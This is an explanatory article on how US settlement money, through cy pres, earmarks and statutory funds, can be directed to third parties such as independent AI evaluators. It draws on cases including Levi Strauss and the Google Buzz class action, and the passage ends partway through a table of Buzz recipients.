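# Directing settlement money to independent research and oversight bodies

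## What does it mean to direct settlement money to a third party?

In the United States, a company sued over harm to the public usually settles before trial. It agrees to pay money and change its conduct, and no court decides whether it broke the law. The money normally goes to the people harmed or to the government that sued. Part of it may instead go to a third party, meaning an organisation that neither suffered the harm nor brought the case, such as a university, a legal aid clinic or a health charity. In 2007, for example, a federal judge approved using more than $5 million left over from an antitrust settlement to endow a centre for competition law at George Washington University.

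California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both enacted in 2025, require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Each law lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer that fails to comply. A breach may leave no customer with a loss to repay, which raises the question of whether settlement money should go to third parties. These could include independent evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, which need income that the developers do not control.

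### The attorney general and the end of a case

Each state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer, who can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. The federal Attorney General holds a separate office. Duties vary by state, but according to *What Attorneys General Do*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, they usually include legal advice to state agencies, civil suits on the state's behalf, and public advocacy in consumer protection and antitrust, the law against monopolies and price-fixing.

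Most state consumer laws give the attorney general the lead in enforcing broad bans on unfair and deceptive business practices. The office can also sue as *parens patriae*, the Latin name for a state's standing to sue on behalf of its residents. An attorney general may seek money for consumers, but neither power makes the office their lawyer, as the association's *Consumer Protection 101* explains. A customer who finds the sum too small therefore cannot instruct the office to hold out for more.

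An attorney general can investigate a company and settle with it without filing a complaint in court. If the state does file one, the case usually ends in a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A company that later breaks the terms has violated a court order, and the state can go back to the court without having to prove the original case.

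The payment has several legal parts. Restitution is money returned to the people who were harmed, based on their losses. A civil penalty is money the company pays to the state for breaking a law, whether or not anyone lost money. Costs repay the state for its lawyers, experts and investigators. The Washington State Attorney General's Office (2025) says that it tries to pay consumers directly wherever that is reasonably feasible, that it recovers its costs, and that civil penalties go to the general fund, the state's main account, which the legislature controls.

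### One settlement of $10 million

Suppose a streaming company kept charging 400,000 customers in one state after they had cancelled, taking $15 from each, or $6 million in total. The attorney general sues, and the company settles for $10 million. This example is invented, but money from real settlements has gone to every destination in the table.

| Amount | Destination | Who decides how to spend it | Main reason |
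|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | The customers, as restitution | Each customer | Compensation |
| $2 million | The general fund, as a civil penalty | The legislature | Deterrence, with democratic control of the spending |
| $1 million | A consumer protection fund | Usually the attorney general | Future enforcement and education |
| $500,000 | The attorney general's costs | The attorney general's office | Repaying the public for the expense of the case |
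| $500,000 | A university, to study how websites obstruct cancellation | The university, under the settlement's terms | Repair of the harm |

Customers have the clearest claim, since the $6 million was theirs, but some will move house, ignore letters or never cash their cheques. If a quarter of the restitution goes uncollected, $1.5 million remains. *No Claim, No Gain*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports the same problem in private consumer cases, where often so few people file claims that only a small fraction of those entitled to money receive any. A court can then divide the leftover money among those who did claim, pass it to the state, give it to a charity or return it to the company, which would pay less because its customers were hard to reach.

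Penalties are usually meant to deter, and who receives the money affects deterrence only if the company benefits from the payment. The streaming company loses $10 million whether the last $500,000 goes to the treasury or to the university. It could benefit from paying the university, for instance, if it had planned to make the same donation anyway or if it can present the payment as philanthropy.

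The argument for sending settlement money to the general fund is that legislators should decide how to spend public money, because they weigh a research grant against schools and roads in public and answer to voters for the result. Carol Kellermann, a former president of New York's Citizens Budget Commission, argued in the *Gotham Gazette* that all litigation proceeds should go to the general fund. She disliked the impression that a single elected official was handing out a large sum on her own. The drawback is that the money loses its connection with the harm, since a legislature doesn't have to spend the streaming company's $2 million on anything to do with subscriptions.

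A consumer protection fund, a separate state account that the attorney general usually spends on enforcement, education or grants, loosely keeps that connection. Greg Zoeller, a former attorney general of Indiana, estimated that his office's fund grew to about $20 million during his tenure, as The Indiana Lawyer reported in *Creation of agency settlement fund rankles Indiana AG*. Some of the money bought naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, for police officers, and some paid for lessons in avoiding online scams. Such funds have irregular income, so a research group that had to pay salaries from one would struggle to plan. An assistant attorney general in Nebraska told legislators that his state's settlement fund took in $5.7 million in fiscal year 2020–21 but less than $50,000 in some earlier years, according to News From The States in *Lawsuit settlement funds obtained by the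 state go to many places, purposes*.

The university's $500,000 is the most forward-looking payment. If the study leads to better cancellation rules, it may spare future customers the same loss. But none of the money goes to the 400,000 people the company overcharged, and someone had to choose this university over every other applicant and over the treasury.

### Cy pres, from wills to lawsuits

The legal idea behind many such payments, *cy pres* (roughly "see pray"), is older than consumer law. Its name shortens a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". English courts of equity, which supervised trusts, developed the doctrine for charitable gifts that had outlived their purpose. The donor was dead and could not rewrite the will, so the court changed the terms when a trustee or the attorney general asked, as *Beyond Donor Intent*, a paper from the ACTEC Foundation, recounts. The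 attorney general spoke for the public, and American attorneys general still represent the public's interest in charitable trusts.

The 1867 Massachusetts case *Jackson v. Phillips* shows the original use. Francis Jackson had left money to build public opposition to slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment then abolished slavery, and some of his relatives asked for the money. The court instead redirected it to educating and supporting formerly enslaved people, the closest charitable purpose still available.

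Courts later applied the method to lawsuits, and the California Supreme Court endorsed it for class settlements in 1986. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Frank v. Gaos* (2019) defines cy pres in class actions as giving money "not amenable to individual claims or meaningful pro rata distribution" to nonprofits whose work indirectly benefits the class. In Jackson's case, the court looked for the closest match to the charitable purpose he had chosen. A company that settles a lawsuit has no such purpose to honour, so "near" has to mean near to paying the victims. Judge Richard Posner has called the term a misnomer in class actions because the payment there serves to punish the defendant.

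### A court approves cy pres in a private class action

In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Private lawyers, known as class counsel, run the case, and the attorney general is not a party. Most class members have little chance to watch the lawyers bargain, so Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23(e) allows a settlement only if the judge finds its terms "fair, reasonable, and adequate", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Is Cy Pres A-OK?* (2018). The settlement over Google Buzz, a social network that Google attached to its email service, resolved a private class action of this kind.

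Courts have allowed cy pres in two situations. In the first, some of the money cannot be delivered to the people it was meant for. In litigation over Lupron, a prostate cancer drug, the defendants set aside $40 million for consumers, and whatever could not reach them went to a cancer centre and a prostate cancer foundation, according to the consumer guide *What Is a Cy Pres Award?*. In the second, each person's share is too small to be worth paying out. If the streaming company had taken ten cents from each of 100 million people, the total would still be $10 million, but finding and paying each person would cost more than ten cents. The whole fund might then go to nonprofits.

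The parties propose the recipients and the judge accepts or rejects them. This process can be loose, as it was in a case against AOL, whose subscribers sued because it had added advertisements to the foot of their emails. They could have won at most about $2 million, or three cents for each of 66 million people, so the two sides agreed on donations. A retired judge who was mediating the talks suggested the Federal Judicial Center Foundation, the Boys and Girls Clubs of Santa Monica and Los Angeles, and a local charity called the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles, with $25,000 for each. The named plaintiffs picked further charities to share $35,000. The trial judge, whose husband sat on the legal aid foundation's board, approved the settlement and remarked that the parties had chosen the recipients.

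Any class member may object to a settlement, as Darren McKinney did in *Nachshin v. AOL*. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to stay on the case but rejected the donations, because the charities had nothing to do with electronic privacy and most of the money would stay in Los Angeles while the class spanned the country. The court required a recipient to fit the aims of the laws behind the suit and the interests of the absent class members. If no organisation fits, the trial court should consider sending the money to the U.S. Treasury.

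Attorneys general can also object to private settlements. The federal Class Action Fairness Act requires the parties to notify them of proposed settlements, and in relatively rare cases they file briefs with the court (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2024, *State AGs take Action in Class Actions*).

Defenders of cy pres argue that the costs of notice and postage would otherwise use up the fund, and that a payment to charity deters better than a refund to the defendant. Critics reply that class members give up their legal claims for little or nothing while their lawyers collect large fees. Some also object on free-speech grounds that the settlement sends members' money to advocacy groups they may not support, an objection the Congressional Research Service also records. This objection is weaker against a civil penalty, because that money belongs to the state rather than to consumers.

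### An attorney general negotiates an earmark

An earmark is a settlement term or statute that reserves money for a stated purpose or recipient. In a public enforcement case, the attorney general and the company can write one into their agreement, as they did for the university in the invented settlement. They may name the recipient, or state only the purpose and leave the recipient to be chosen later.

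Washington State chooses recipients after a court has allowed the distribution. A court may do so when the state's attorney general cannot practicably pay consumers. The state also calls this a cy pres distribution, although no private class action is involved. The court order restricts the money to addressing the kind of harm in the complaint, and only applicants whose programmes match may receive it. In a debt-collection case, the order reserved the money for debt counselling or similar services, and a consumer law centre received $40,030.51. An antitrust case about medical care on the Kitsap Peninsula yielded $2.5 million, which the state divided among five local health providers, with about two-thirds going to Peninsula Community Health Services.

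People the company harmed have a weaker position here than in a class action. They are not members of a class, so Rule 23 gives them no right to object. A judge can decline to enter a consent judgment, but may never see the terms if the attorney general settles without filing a complaint. Much of the scrutiny therefore falls to the legislature. Washington's attorney general must report cy pres awards to the legislature's fiscal committees every year. New Hampshire's statute on the *Disposition of Funds Obtained by the Attorney General* bars spending until a legislative committee authorises it, unless another law already decides the matter. Wisconsin's legislators sued their attorney general over the account in which he placed settlement money and lost, as Courthouse News reported in *Wisconsin Supreme Court settles political dispute over settlement funds*.

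### A statute creates a fund that makes grants

A legislature can also decide by statute where a category of settlement money will go. Minnesota law requires money from the attorney general's settlements over the marketing and sale of opioids to go into a settlement account within the state's opiate epidemic response fund. In New York, a statute set up an opioid settlement fund with its own board, and the legislature appropriates the money with input from the attorney general's office. Kellermann would have preferred the general fund but still considered the New York arrangement an improvement on the earlier practice.

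Under such a law, the legislature chooses the purpose and an agency or board usually chooses the grantees. The company that pays ordinarily has no say in either choice, whereas a company that negotiates an earmark can press for a recipient it likes. Objections go through politics more than through the courts. Legislators can vote against the statute, question the board's choices at budget time, or amend the law to send the money elsewhere. Setting up the system also takes time. When Kellermann wrote, New York had not yet appointed its full board, and she expected the state to miss the statute's 1 November deadline for choosing recipients.

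## What gives an attorney general the power to choose who receives the money?

An attorney general's power to choose a recipient comes from the right to sue, which gives the state leverage over a company that would rather settle. Once the company agrees to the terms, it is bound by them. A legislature can still forbid the attorney general to make that kind of agreement. New York has done so with a few exceptions, while California gives its attorney general more freedom. These are the two states whose frontier AI laws could lead to such settlements.

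### The right to sue and the company's consent

Attorneys general can sue under both statutes and common law, the rules judges have built up through past cases. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *California § 16760*, the attorney general may sue as parens patriae for residents who lost money through an antitrust violation. The state can recover three times their loss, and it needs the court's approval to settle. The section also preserves the office's older common-law powers. The New York Executive Law's *General Duties* (2025) allows the attorney general to ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law and to order restitution and damages. Instead of suing, the office may accept a written promise to stop, known as an assurance of discontinuance.

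These laws mostly set out what a court may order after the state wins, but a settlement can go further. In California, remedies after a trial generally depend on which law the company broke, while settlement terms are mostly whatever the state and the company agree to, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Increasing Oversight of the State Litigation Deposit Fund* (2021). For example, a settlement might reserve money for housing grants.

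A company's consent to a settlement does not expand the attorney general's authority. If state law forbids the attorney general to agree to a payment to a university, the company's willingness to pay does not change that.

*Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (Laroia and Slaiman, 2026) proposes that attorneys general use technology settlements to pay for public education and independent research on AI harms. It argues that many offices already have the leeway to support causes that fit the purpose of the case, but acknowledges that some states may need new legislation before they could use fines and penalties this way.

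### Levi Strauss and the money that consumers never collected

The California Supreme Court's *State of California v. Levi Strauss & Co* (1986) set out the options for money that cannot reach the people it was meant for. California's attorney general had accused the jeans maker of pressing retailers to keep prices high. He sued both on behalf of a class of consumers and as parens patriae, two kinds of lawsuit that are usually separate. The company agreed to pay $12.5 million if the court certified the class, which it did, and $5.5 million otherwise. About $9.3 million was for consumers, or roughly $3 each.

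Hannah Kerner, who intervened with the backing of several community groups, thought the individual payments were too small to be worth making. She proposed a nonprofit that would use the whole fund for consumer research and litigation, and that could also receive money from later settlements. The governor would appoint five of its nine directors, and the attorney general would appoint the other four.

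The trial court approved individual refunds instead. The state mailed notices to 8.6 million households, which returned 1.4 million forms claiming 37 million pairs of jeans. Few people keep a receipt for jeans for several years, so the court accepted most claims without proof. It required notarized confirmation of the largest 5 percent of claims, and more than 80 percent of those claims were never returned.

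By the time the appeal ended, up to half of the claimants might have moved, and the fund had earned years of interest. The Supreme Court upheld the settlement because nobody would gain from restarting a six-year-old case. It then considered what to do with the leftover money. Two of the options involved escheat, the transfer of unclaimed property to the government.

| Method | How it works | The court's assessment |
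|---|---|---|
| Price rollback | The company lowers its prices for a time | Useful for things people buy often, but unfair to competitors in a market like jeans |
| Earmarked escheat | A government body spends the money on projects that help people who did not claim | Cheap to run, but depends on the government's cooperation |
| General escheat | The money goes to the general fund | Easy, but a last resort because the benefit is spread across all taxpayers |
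| Consumer trust fund | A board appointed by the court spends the money in consumers' interests | Keeps the money out of the general fund, but a new organisation has its own costs |
| Claimant fund sharing | People who filed claims divide the money | Pays consumers directly, but gives nothing to those who did not claim |

In an older example of earmarked escheat, a San Francisco streetcar railway had overcharged its passengers by more than $700,000, and they claimed less than $15,000 of it. The city had since bought the railway, so the court gave the city the rest to improve the service, reasoning that the overcharged passengers would ride in better streetcars.

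The Supreme Court told trial judges to compare the methods on four points. The first is how much compensation class members would receive, including those who never claimed, and the second is what proportion of the class would benefit. The third is how much of the benefit would go to outsiders, and whether that would still serve the law behind the case. The fourth is what the method would cost to run. A research grant does badly on direct compensation, since no customer receives a cheque, but it can do better on the proportion of the class that benefits, because useful findings may help people who never opened the notice.

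Applying these criteria, the court found "considerable merit" in using the leftover money for a consumer trust fund, but it left the decision to the trial judge. Justice Malcolm Lucas, who dissented on this point, called such a fund essentially untested. For guidance, he also looked to the state's parens patriae statute, which at the time sent leftover money to the general fund. The majority replied that the statute did not restrict class actions, even when an attorney general brought class and parens patriae claims together.

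Even after the opinion, the state controller's office told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the justices had only suggested a trust fund and that the money should revert to the general fund. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986) reported a poll in which consumers entitled to refunds favoured the trust by eight to one. At least $5 million was likely to go unclaimed.

California law now gives an attorney general a firmer legal basis for directing money in antitrust cases. Section 16760 lets the court use cy pres in a parens patriae suit "as a way of providing value to persons injured", and it treats whatever remains as unclaimed property. The legal basis is less certain in other consumer cases. *Kraus v. Trinity Management Services, Inc.* was a private suit over unlawful tenant fees. The trial judge ordered the landlord to pay the fees of untraceable tenants into a fund for tenants' rights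 work, but the California Supreme Court allowed that kind of fund only in class actions, according to FindLaw. The ruling does not prevent a company from agreeing to make such a payment.

The justices in *Levi Strauss* also worried about who would choose the recipients. The majority warned that an organisation hoping to administer the money may see a "pot of gold" for projects that do little for the class. Justice John Sutter extended the warning to elected officials. George Deukmejian, then attorney general, had planned to appear in television advertisements for the refunds shortly before he ran for governor, but the actor Michael Landon replaced him after Kerner objected. An attorney general can gain publicity from refunds as well as from grants, so sending all the money to consumers would not remove the temptation to seek it.

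### States that restrict the bargain

North Carolina gives its attorney general almost no power to choose who receives settlement money. Under the North Carolina General Statutes' *Disposition of funds received by the State or a State agency*, settlement money that the state receives "shall remain unexpended until the funds are appropriated by the General Assembly". The attorney general also "shall have no authority to include or agree to terms or conditions" that award money to anyone except other parties to the case, consumers owed a refund or damages, and their lawyers. An attorney general who wanted to pay for AI testing could recommend it in writing to the chairs of the legislature's appropriations committees, but they would not have to follow the recommendation.

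Minnesota's statute *Proceeds of Litigation or Settlement* similarly bars officials from settling "in a manner that would result in money being distributed" to anyone "other than the state". Whatever an official recovers "is state money and must be deposited in the general fund". People who were harmed may still receive their share, but if the state cannot find them, or if paying them would cost more than it is worth, the money goes to the general fund. In class actions, courts have allowed cy pres, which sends the money to a third party instead, in the same two situations.

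The legislature has, however, made exceptions for some harms besides opioids. Money from settlements over the marketing of e-cigarettes goes to a tobacco prevention account. When the state's pollution agency recovers a civil penalty of $250,000 or more for a permit violation, 40 percent goes to the local community health board. The board must meet with residents the pollution may have affected and use their concerns to design a project. A similar exception could support AI evaluation, but the legislature would have to enact it.

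New York restricts both what officials can agree to in a settlement and how they can spend the money. Section 63 of the New York Executive Law denies state officials the authority to accept any term that gives them, the company or a third party "control or discretion over how any moneys to be paid by the settling party" are spent. An attorney general can't avoid this ban by settling a claim before filing it. The New York State Finance Law's *Payments, transfers and deposits* (2024) prevents officials from spending settlement money "except pursuant to an appropriation". An agency may hold the money in its own account for no more than thirty days before it goes to the state treasury or a fund the treasury manages. The New York General Business Law's *Monies recovered* (2014) applies the same spending rule to antitrust recoveries.

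Both New York rules have exceptions, including ones for identifiable victims, pollution clean-up and opioid settlements, but neither has one for technology research. Laroia and Slaiman cite New York as a state that already sends settlement money to community groups, including environmental money for botanical gardens. Those payments may fit the pollution exception, which would not apply to money from an AI case. Another exception covers money recovered for an endowment of the State University of New York. It would probably not cover a grant to a university laboratory from a penalty for breaking an AI law, because the state would not have recovered the penalty for the endowment.

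The New York ban applies only to the state's own claims. If several states settled with one developer, New York's share would have to follow these rules, but another state could direct its share to an outside organisation if its laws allowed.

At the end of fiscal year 2019–20, California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, held $633 million in a Litigation Deposit Fund outside the state budget. The Legislative Analyst's Office complained that once money arrived, the department decided when to release it and could benefit from its own decisions, while legislators received little useful information about the fund.

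Since July 2023, section 16427 of the California Government Code has required the department to move new deposits to the general fund or to "a state special fund subject to legislative oversight". The department has three months to do so once the money has arrived and the case is final, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law. The rule exempts money that a settlement or judgment reserves "for specific claimants as direct restitution or compensation". If a court ordered the deposit, the department must also pay whomever the court directs. For cases that the attorney general brings jointly with district or city attorneys, *CA Gov't Code Section 26506* sets a broader rule, under which the proceeds "shall be paid as approved by the court".

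Section 16427 does not forbid the attorney general from agreeing that a company will pay an outside organisation directly. A California settlement might therefore send money to an AI evaluator in this way, which New York no longer allows. Other California laws may still determine where the money goes, depending on the claim. For instance, the state's share of money from unfair competition cases must support the enforcement of consumer protection laws.

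California also funds grants from enforcement money by statute. According to the California Department of Finance, fines and settlements under the state's consumer privacy law go into a fund that first covers the costs of the courts and the attorney general. Section 1798.160 of the Civil Code, which voters amended in 2020, sets aside 9 percent of the remainder for privacy grants. A similar law could support AI evaluation without requiring the attorney general to choose a recipient during negotiations. Legislators can also redirect money after a settlement, as they did with California's share of a national mortgage settlement, which led to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *National Asian American Coalition, et al v. Gavin Newsom, et al* (2019).

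### How close must the spending be to the harm?

An attorney general who may name a recipient still has to justify the choice. The Washington State Attorney General's Office has a rule that the wording of a court order "must match the allegations in the complaint", and it has applied this rule to very different cases. After a case against a gun dealer over large-capacity magazines, about $1.9 million went to twelve law enforcement agencies to promote firearm safety, reduce gun violence and support victims. After a veterans' charity misled its donors, $95,000 went to another charity serving military personnel.

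The annual report to the legislature, required since 2009, must disclose the intended use of each new award. Disclosure helps only if the record is complete. The office's public list shows $200,000 from a case about mismanaged charitable assets going to a community foundation's Social Justice & Resiliency Fund, but the court-ordered use is blank. A legislator could not tell from the entry whether the grant matched the order.

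In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied a stricter test. He had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and he had to decide on remedies. The states suing alongside the federal government wanted Google to pay for a public education campaign explaining what the company had done and what other search engines people could use (Colorado Attorney General, 2024). The campaign might also include short-term payments to users who tried a competitor (El Semanario, 2024). In a later brief, the plaintiffs argued that the campaign would lower barriers to competition and strengthen the other remedies (Department of Justice, 2025).

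Mehta rejected the states' proposal. He found that they had not connected the agreements at issue, which made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers, with the public's opinion of other search engines. He also called the proposal's "lack of specifics" fatal, as Laroia and Slaiman recount. They treat the ruling as a guide for the next attempt and expect the connection to be easier to prove in consumer protection cases, where what customers believed is often central.

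A state that asked a court to make an unwilling AI developer pay for testing would probably face the same questions. If the developer had concealed a serious incident, the state might argue that the concealment deprived the public of information about the model's dangers, and that outside testing would supply it. The state would also need a plan specifying the tests, their cost and who would run them.

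The ruling does not limit settlements, because Google had not agreed to the campaign. A judge who imposes a remedy on an unwilling company has to tie it to the violation and to the court's legal powers. A company that settles can agree to more. In *Firefighters v. Cleveland* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a consent decree, the federal term for a consent judgment, can provide broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial. The decree must still fall within the general scope of the case and serve the aims of the law on which the case is based. A consent judgment that made a developer pay for AI testing would therefore be easier to defend than one that made it pay for an unrelated museum, even if the company agreed to both.

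### Federal officials have less room

The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires federal officials who receive money for the government to deposit it in the U.S. Treasury. The $5 billion from Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission therefore went to the Treasury, and the commission could not spend any of it on public education. Congress has made an exception for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which may use civil penalties for consumer education. Laroia and Slaiman would like Congress to do the same for the Federal Trade Commission.

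It is open to dispute whether the Act covers money that a company pays directly to a third party, since no federal official receives it. The Justice Department has changed its policy on such payments several times. In 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions prohibited most settlement payments to outside groups that were neither victims nor parties to the case. Merrick Garland allowed them again in 2022, with conditions that included a strong connection between the project and the violation. His rules also barred government lawyers from proposing a particular recipient or keeping control of the money after the settlement. Pam Bondi reinstated the prohibition in February 2025.

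These policies bind federal lawyers, not state attorneys general. They show how fragile an arrangement is when it depends on one official's policy. An evaluator that hired staff in 2024 hoping for federal settlement money would have lost that prospect a year later, without a vote in Congress.

### Does the money belong to the state?

The main constitutional objection concerns the separation of powers. Legislatures decide how to spend public money, and attorneys general enforce the law. An attorney general who directs settlement money to a favoured group can create a public programme that no legislature approved. Critics have a good example in a North Carolina agreement over hog farm waste, described in Carolina Journal's *Appeals court decision may end slush funds for governor, N.C. executive branch*. The money sat in a private bank account, and the attorney general alone chose which environmental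 organisations received it.

Defenders reply that legislatures control state revenue, and money the state never receives is not revenue. New York's finance law accepts a limited version of this argument. If an agency is merely holding money that belongs to another person or organisation, it may pass the money on without an appropriation.

The reply is strongest for restitution. In the hypothetical streaming case, the $6 million came from customers, and the state had no claim to keep it. If some customers could not be found, giving their share to a group that helps subscribers would arguably keep it closer to its owners than putting it in the general fund. Minnesota's legislature takes a different view of where such money should go, but that view doesn't depend on the overcharges having been state funds to begin with.

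Penalties are a harder case. Suppose the streaming company was ready to pay a civil penalty of $2 million, and the attorney general accepted $1.5 million on condition that the company give the other $500,000 to a university. The state never received that $500,000, but the treasury would have had it if the attorney general had chosen differently. The reply that the state never received the money is stronger if the state could not have collected it, perhaps because the law capped the penalty at $1.5 million. Outsiders will rarely know whether the state could have collected it, since the two sides negotiate in private.

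The attorney general's control over the money after the settlement also matters. The hog farm money may never have entered the state treasury, but an official who chooses grant recipients every year is doing much the same work as a legislature's appropriations committee. A single payment to a recipient named in a published agreement raises less concern because the official has no continuing fund to distribute.

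Who owns the settlement money matters less in North Carolina and New York, which limit the terms officials may agree to. An attorney general there gains little by arguing that the money never reached the treasury, because the law forbids the settlement term itself. The objection is somewhat weaker in Washington, where a court must allow the distribution and legislators receive an annual report, although the legislature does not choose the recipients.

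The objection is also hard to reconcile with settlement terms that require a company to act. Attorneys general routinely make companies change their products or improve their compliance, which can cost far more than a grant, yet few people regard that cost as money taken from the treasury. Minnesota law makes a similar distinction in pollution cases. A company may agree to carry out an environmental project that the law did not require, and the state does not count the project as part of the civil penalty. A settlement might likewise require a frontier developer to have an outside organisation test its models. In New York, the attorney general would first have to show that the developer's payments to the tester were a cost of complying with the settlement rather than money whose use the state had directed.

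## What happened to the Google Buzz settlement money?

In 2011, a federal court in San Jose awarded about $6 million of the Google Buzz settlement to fourteen nonprofits and university centres. The case was a private class action, so no attorney general negotiated the deal or chose who received the money. Google notified federal and state officials of the terms, but its lawyers and class counsel drew up the list of recipients. Judge James Ware approved the list with changes. Several privacy groups had complained that the lawyers favoured organisations that already received money from Google. Ware had ordered every nominee to disclose such funding, which gave the groups figures to support their complaint.

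### What Buzz exposed

Google launched Buzz inside Gmail on 9 February 2010. Users followed other people's posts, and Buzz suggested whom to follow based partly on the people they emailed and chatted with most. The resulting lists could appear on users' public Google profiles, so anyone who knew how Buzz compiled them could guess a stranger's most frequent contacts. This was the main complaint that Mason, Solen and colleagues (2010) described on behalf of Gmail users in *Notice of Motion and Memorandum in Support of Motion for Order*. Gary Mason was lead class counsel.

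The contacts became visible if people activated Buzz without changing the default settings, according to MediaPost's *Google's $8.5M Buzz Settlement Approved*. Courthouse News' *Judge Approves Google's $8.5M Buzz Settlement* quotes the original lawsuit, which warned that contact lists could reveal a doctor's patients, a lawyer's clients, or a support group used by a gay person who had not come out.

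Google revised Buzz within a week, replacing automatic following with suggestions and making it easier to hide the lists. Eva Hibnick still filed a class action on 17 February for everyone in the United States whose Gmail account had received Buzz. She and later plaintiffs accused Google of breaking federal laws on electronic communications and computer fraud, along with California privacy and unfair competition law. Google denied any wrongdoing. JURIST's *Federal judge approves Google Buzz privacy settlement* (2011) reported that the company stressed that settling did not mean admitting liability.

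The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had complained to the Federal Trade Commission the day before Hibnick sued. The commission announced its own settlement with Google on 30 March 2011. Google agreed to set up a privacy programme covering all its products and to undergo independent audits every two years for twenty years. EPIC's *Cy Pres Applicants' Reply in Support of Objection* (Rotenberg, Verdi and colleagues, 2011) explains that Google also had to obtain users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties. The commission had no part in distributing the class action money, but EPIC later based its main argument for a share on the commission's case.

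### An $8.5 million fund with nothing for most users

After about fourteen hours of mediation in June 2010, Google agreed to pay $8.5 million into a fund and to teach users more about privacy on Buzz. The money would pay the lawyers, compensate the lead plaintiffs and support "existing organizations focused on Internet privacy policy or privacy education", according to EPIC's *Google Settles Buzz Lawsuit, Allocates Funds for Internet Privacy Groups* (2010). Class counsel considered the restriction to existing organizations an improvement on an earlier Facebook settlement, whose money had gone to a new foundation that, they wrote, Facebook had created and controlled.

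The court awarded the lawyers $2,125,000, or 25 percent of the fund, and each class representative $2,500. Other Gmail users received no money. Mason and colleagues estimated that the United States had 37 million Gmail users, so dividing the whole fund equally would have given each about 23 cents, less than the cost of sending it. They also reviewed thousands of pages of evidence, including feedback from Buzz users, and found no one who claimed to have lost money.

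Finally, the lawyers pointed to statutory damages, which would have been the users' main remedy if the case had succeeded at trial. A law sets these damages in advance, regardless of a person's actual loss. The lawyers argued that such damages serve purposes other than compensation, and that funding privacy groups would serve those purposes better than small payments to users.

Three class members disagreed. In *Objections to Proposed Order and Final Judgment*, their lawyers, Furman, Harris and colleagues (2011), argued that a settlement should not pay only third parties when federal privacy laws provide for damages. The figure of 23 cents does not fully answer their objection, because each share would have been larger if class counsel had secured a larger settlement. However, Ware agreed with class counsel that going to trial carried significant risks.

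Only 578 people opted out, and Ware took the small number as a sign that the class supported the settlement. This is weak evidence, because opting out preserved the right to sue Google separately, which few people would do over an injury that had cost them no money.

Mason told reporters that the settlement had "many benefits to class members", including the money for privacy education (Fortune, *Buzzkill Google settles Google Buzz privacy suit for $8.5 million donation*, 2010). The Washington Legal Foundation, a critic of class actions, answered that the class members had suffered no injury and that the case had enriched lawyers and activist groups. It also doubted that grants to those groups would benefit Gmail users even indirectly.

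### The judge changes the selection process

The original plan gave Google a large part in choosing the recipients. Class counsel would hire an outside organisation to look for candidates while Google looked for its own. The two sides would then negotiate a final list with help from the mediator, retired federal judge Fern Smith.

Class members objected at a hearing on 7 February 2011. Ware agreed that the plan lacked "the requisite specificity and oversight" and replaced it nine days later with a new procedure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re. Nomination Process for Cy Pres Recipients* (2011) required the parties to invite nominations and class counsel to submit a single list by 28 March.

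Each nomination had to give the organisation's name and address and describe its established work on internet privacy. It had to state how long the organisation had done that work, how the work would benefit the class, and the budgets of both the organisation and the privacy programme. It also had to disclose how much Google had contributed to the organisation in 2010, apart from the settlement. Ware reserved the right to choose recipients of his own.

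Class counsel hired the Rose Foundation for $60,000 to administer the nominations, according to *Class Counsel's Final Application for Reimbursement of Expenses* by Mason, Solen and colleagues. Applicants had about two weeks to apply. The parties received 77 applications for more than $35 million in total, almost six times what was available. Lawyers for both sides then agreed on twelve groups, and class counsel filed the list on 25 March.

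EPIC and seven other rejected applicants objected on 30 March, the day the Federal Trade Commission announced its settlement. The three class members filed their objection the same day. Class counsel responded to both on 4 April, and EPIC replied three days later. Ware issued his final order on 31 May.

### Fourteen recipients

Ware kept all twelve groups and added EPIC and the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, allocating $500,000 to each of the two. The total stayed the same, so other recipients had to receive less. He described the two additions as his only changes to the list and did not explain how he arrived at the new amounts.

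Reports of the award to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) differ, partly because of a misprint. Ware's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2011) put the award at $7,000,000, more than the total available for all the recipients. Two days later, his *Amended Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2011) corrected it to $700,000. *Court Issues Final Order and Approves Awards in Google Buzz Settlement*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, repeats the misprint. The Washington Legal Foundation gives $1 million, the amount class counsel had proposed.

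The table compares the corrected awards with the amounts requested by Mason, Solen and Ram (2011), in *[Proposed] Order and Final Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*. The last column lists any information in the filings about each group's income from Google in 2010.

| Recipient | Proposed | Awarded | Google money in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes, less than 0.1% of its budget |
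| American Civil Liberties Union | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | None reported |
| Berkeley Center for Law & Technology | $200,000 | $500,000 | None reported, though objectors found Google among its sponsors |
| Berkman Center for Internet & Society, Harvard | $700,000 | $500,000 | Yes, 5.6% of its budget |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes, 9% of its budget |
| Center for Internet & Society, Stanford | $600,000 | $500,000 | Yes, a significant share of its budget |
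| Electronic Privacy Information Center | None | $500,000 | $200 to match gifts from Google employees |
| Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, Santa Clara | None | $500,000 | No figure in the court's order |
| CyLab Usability, Privacy & Security Lab, Carnegie Mellon | $350,000 | $350,000 | Yes, a significant share of its budget |
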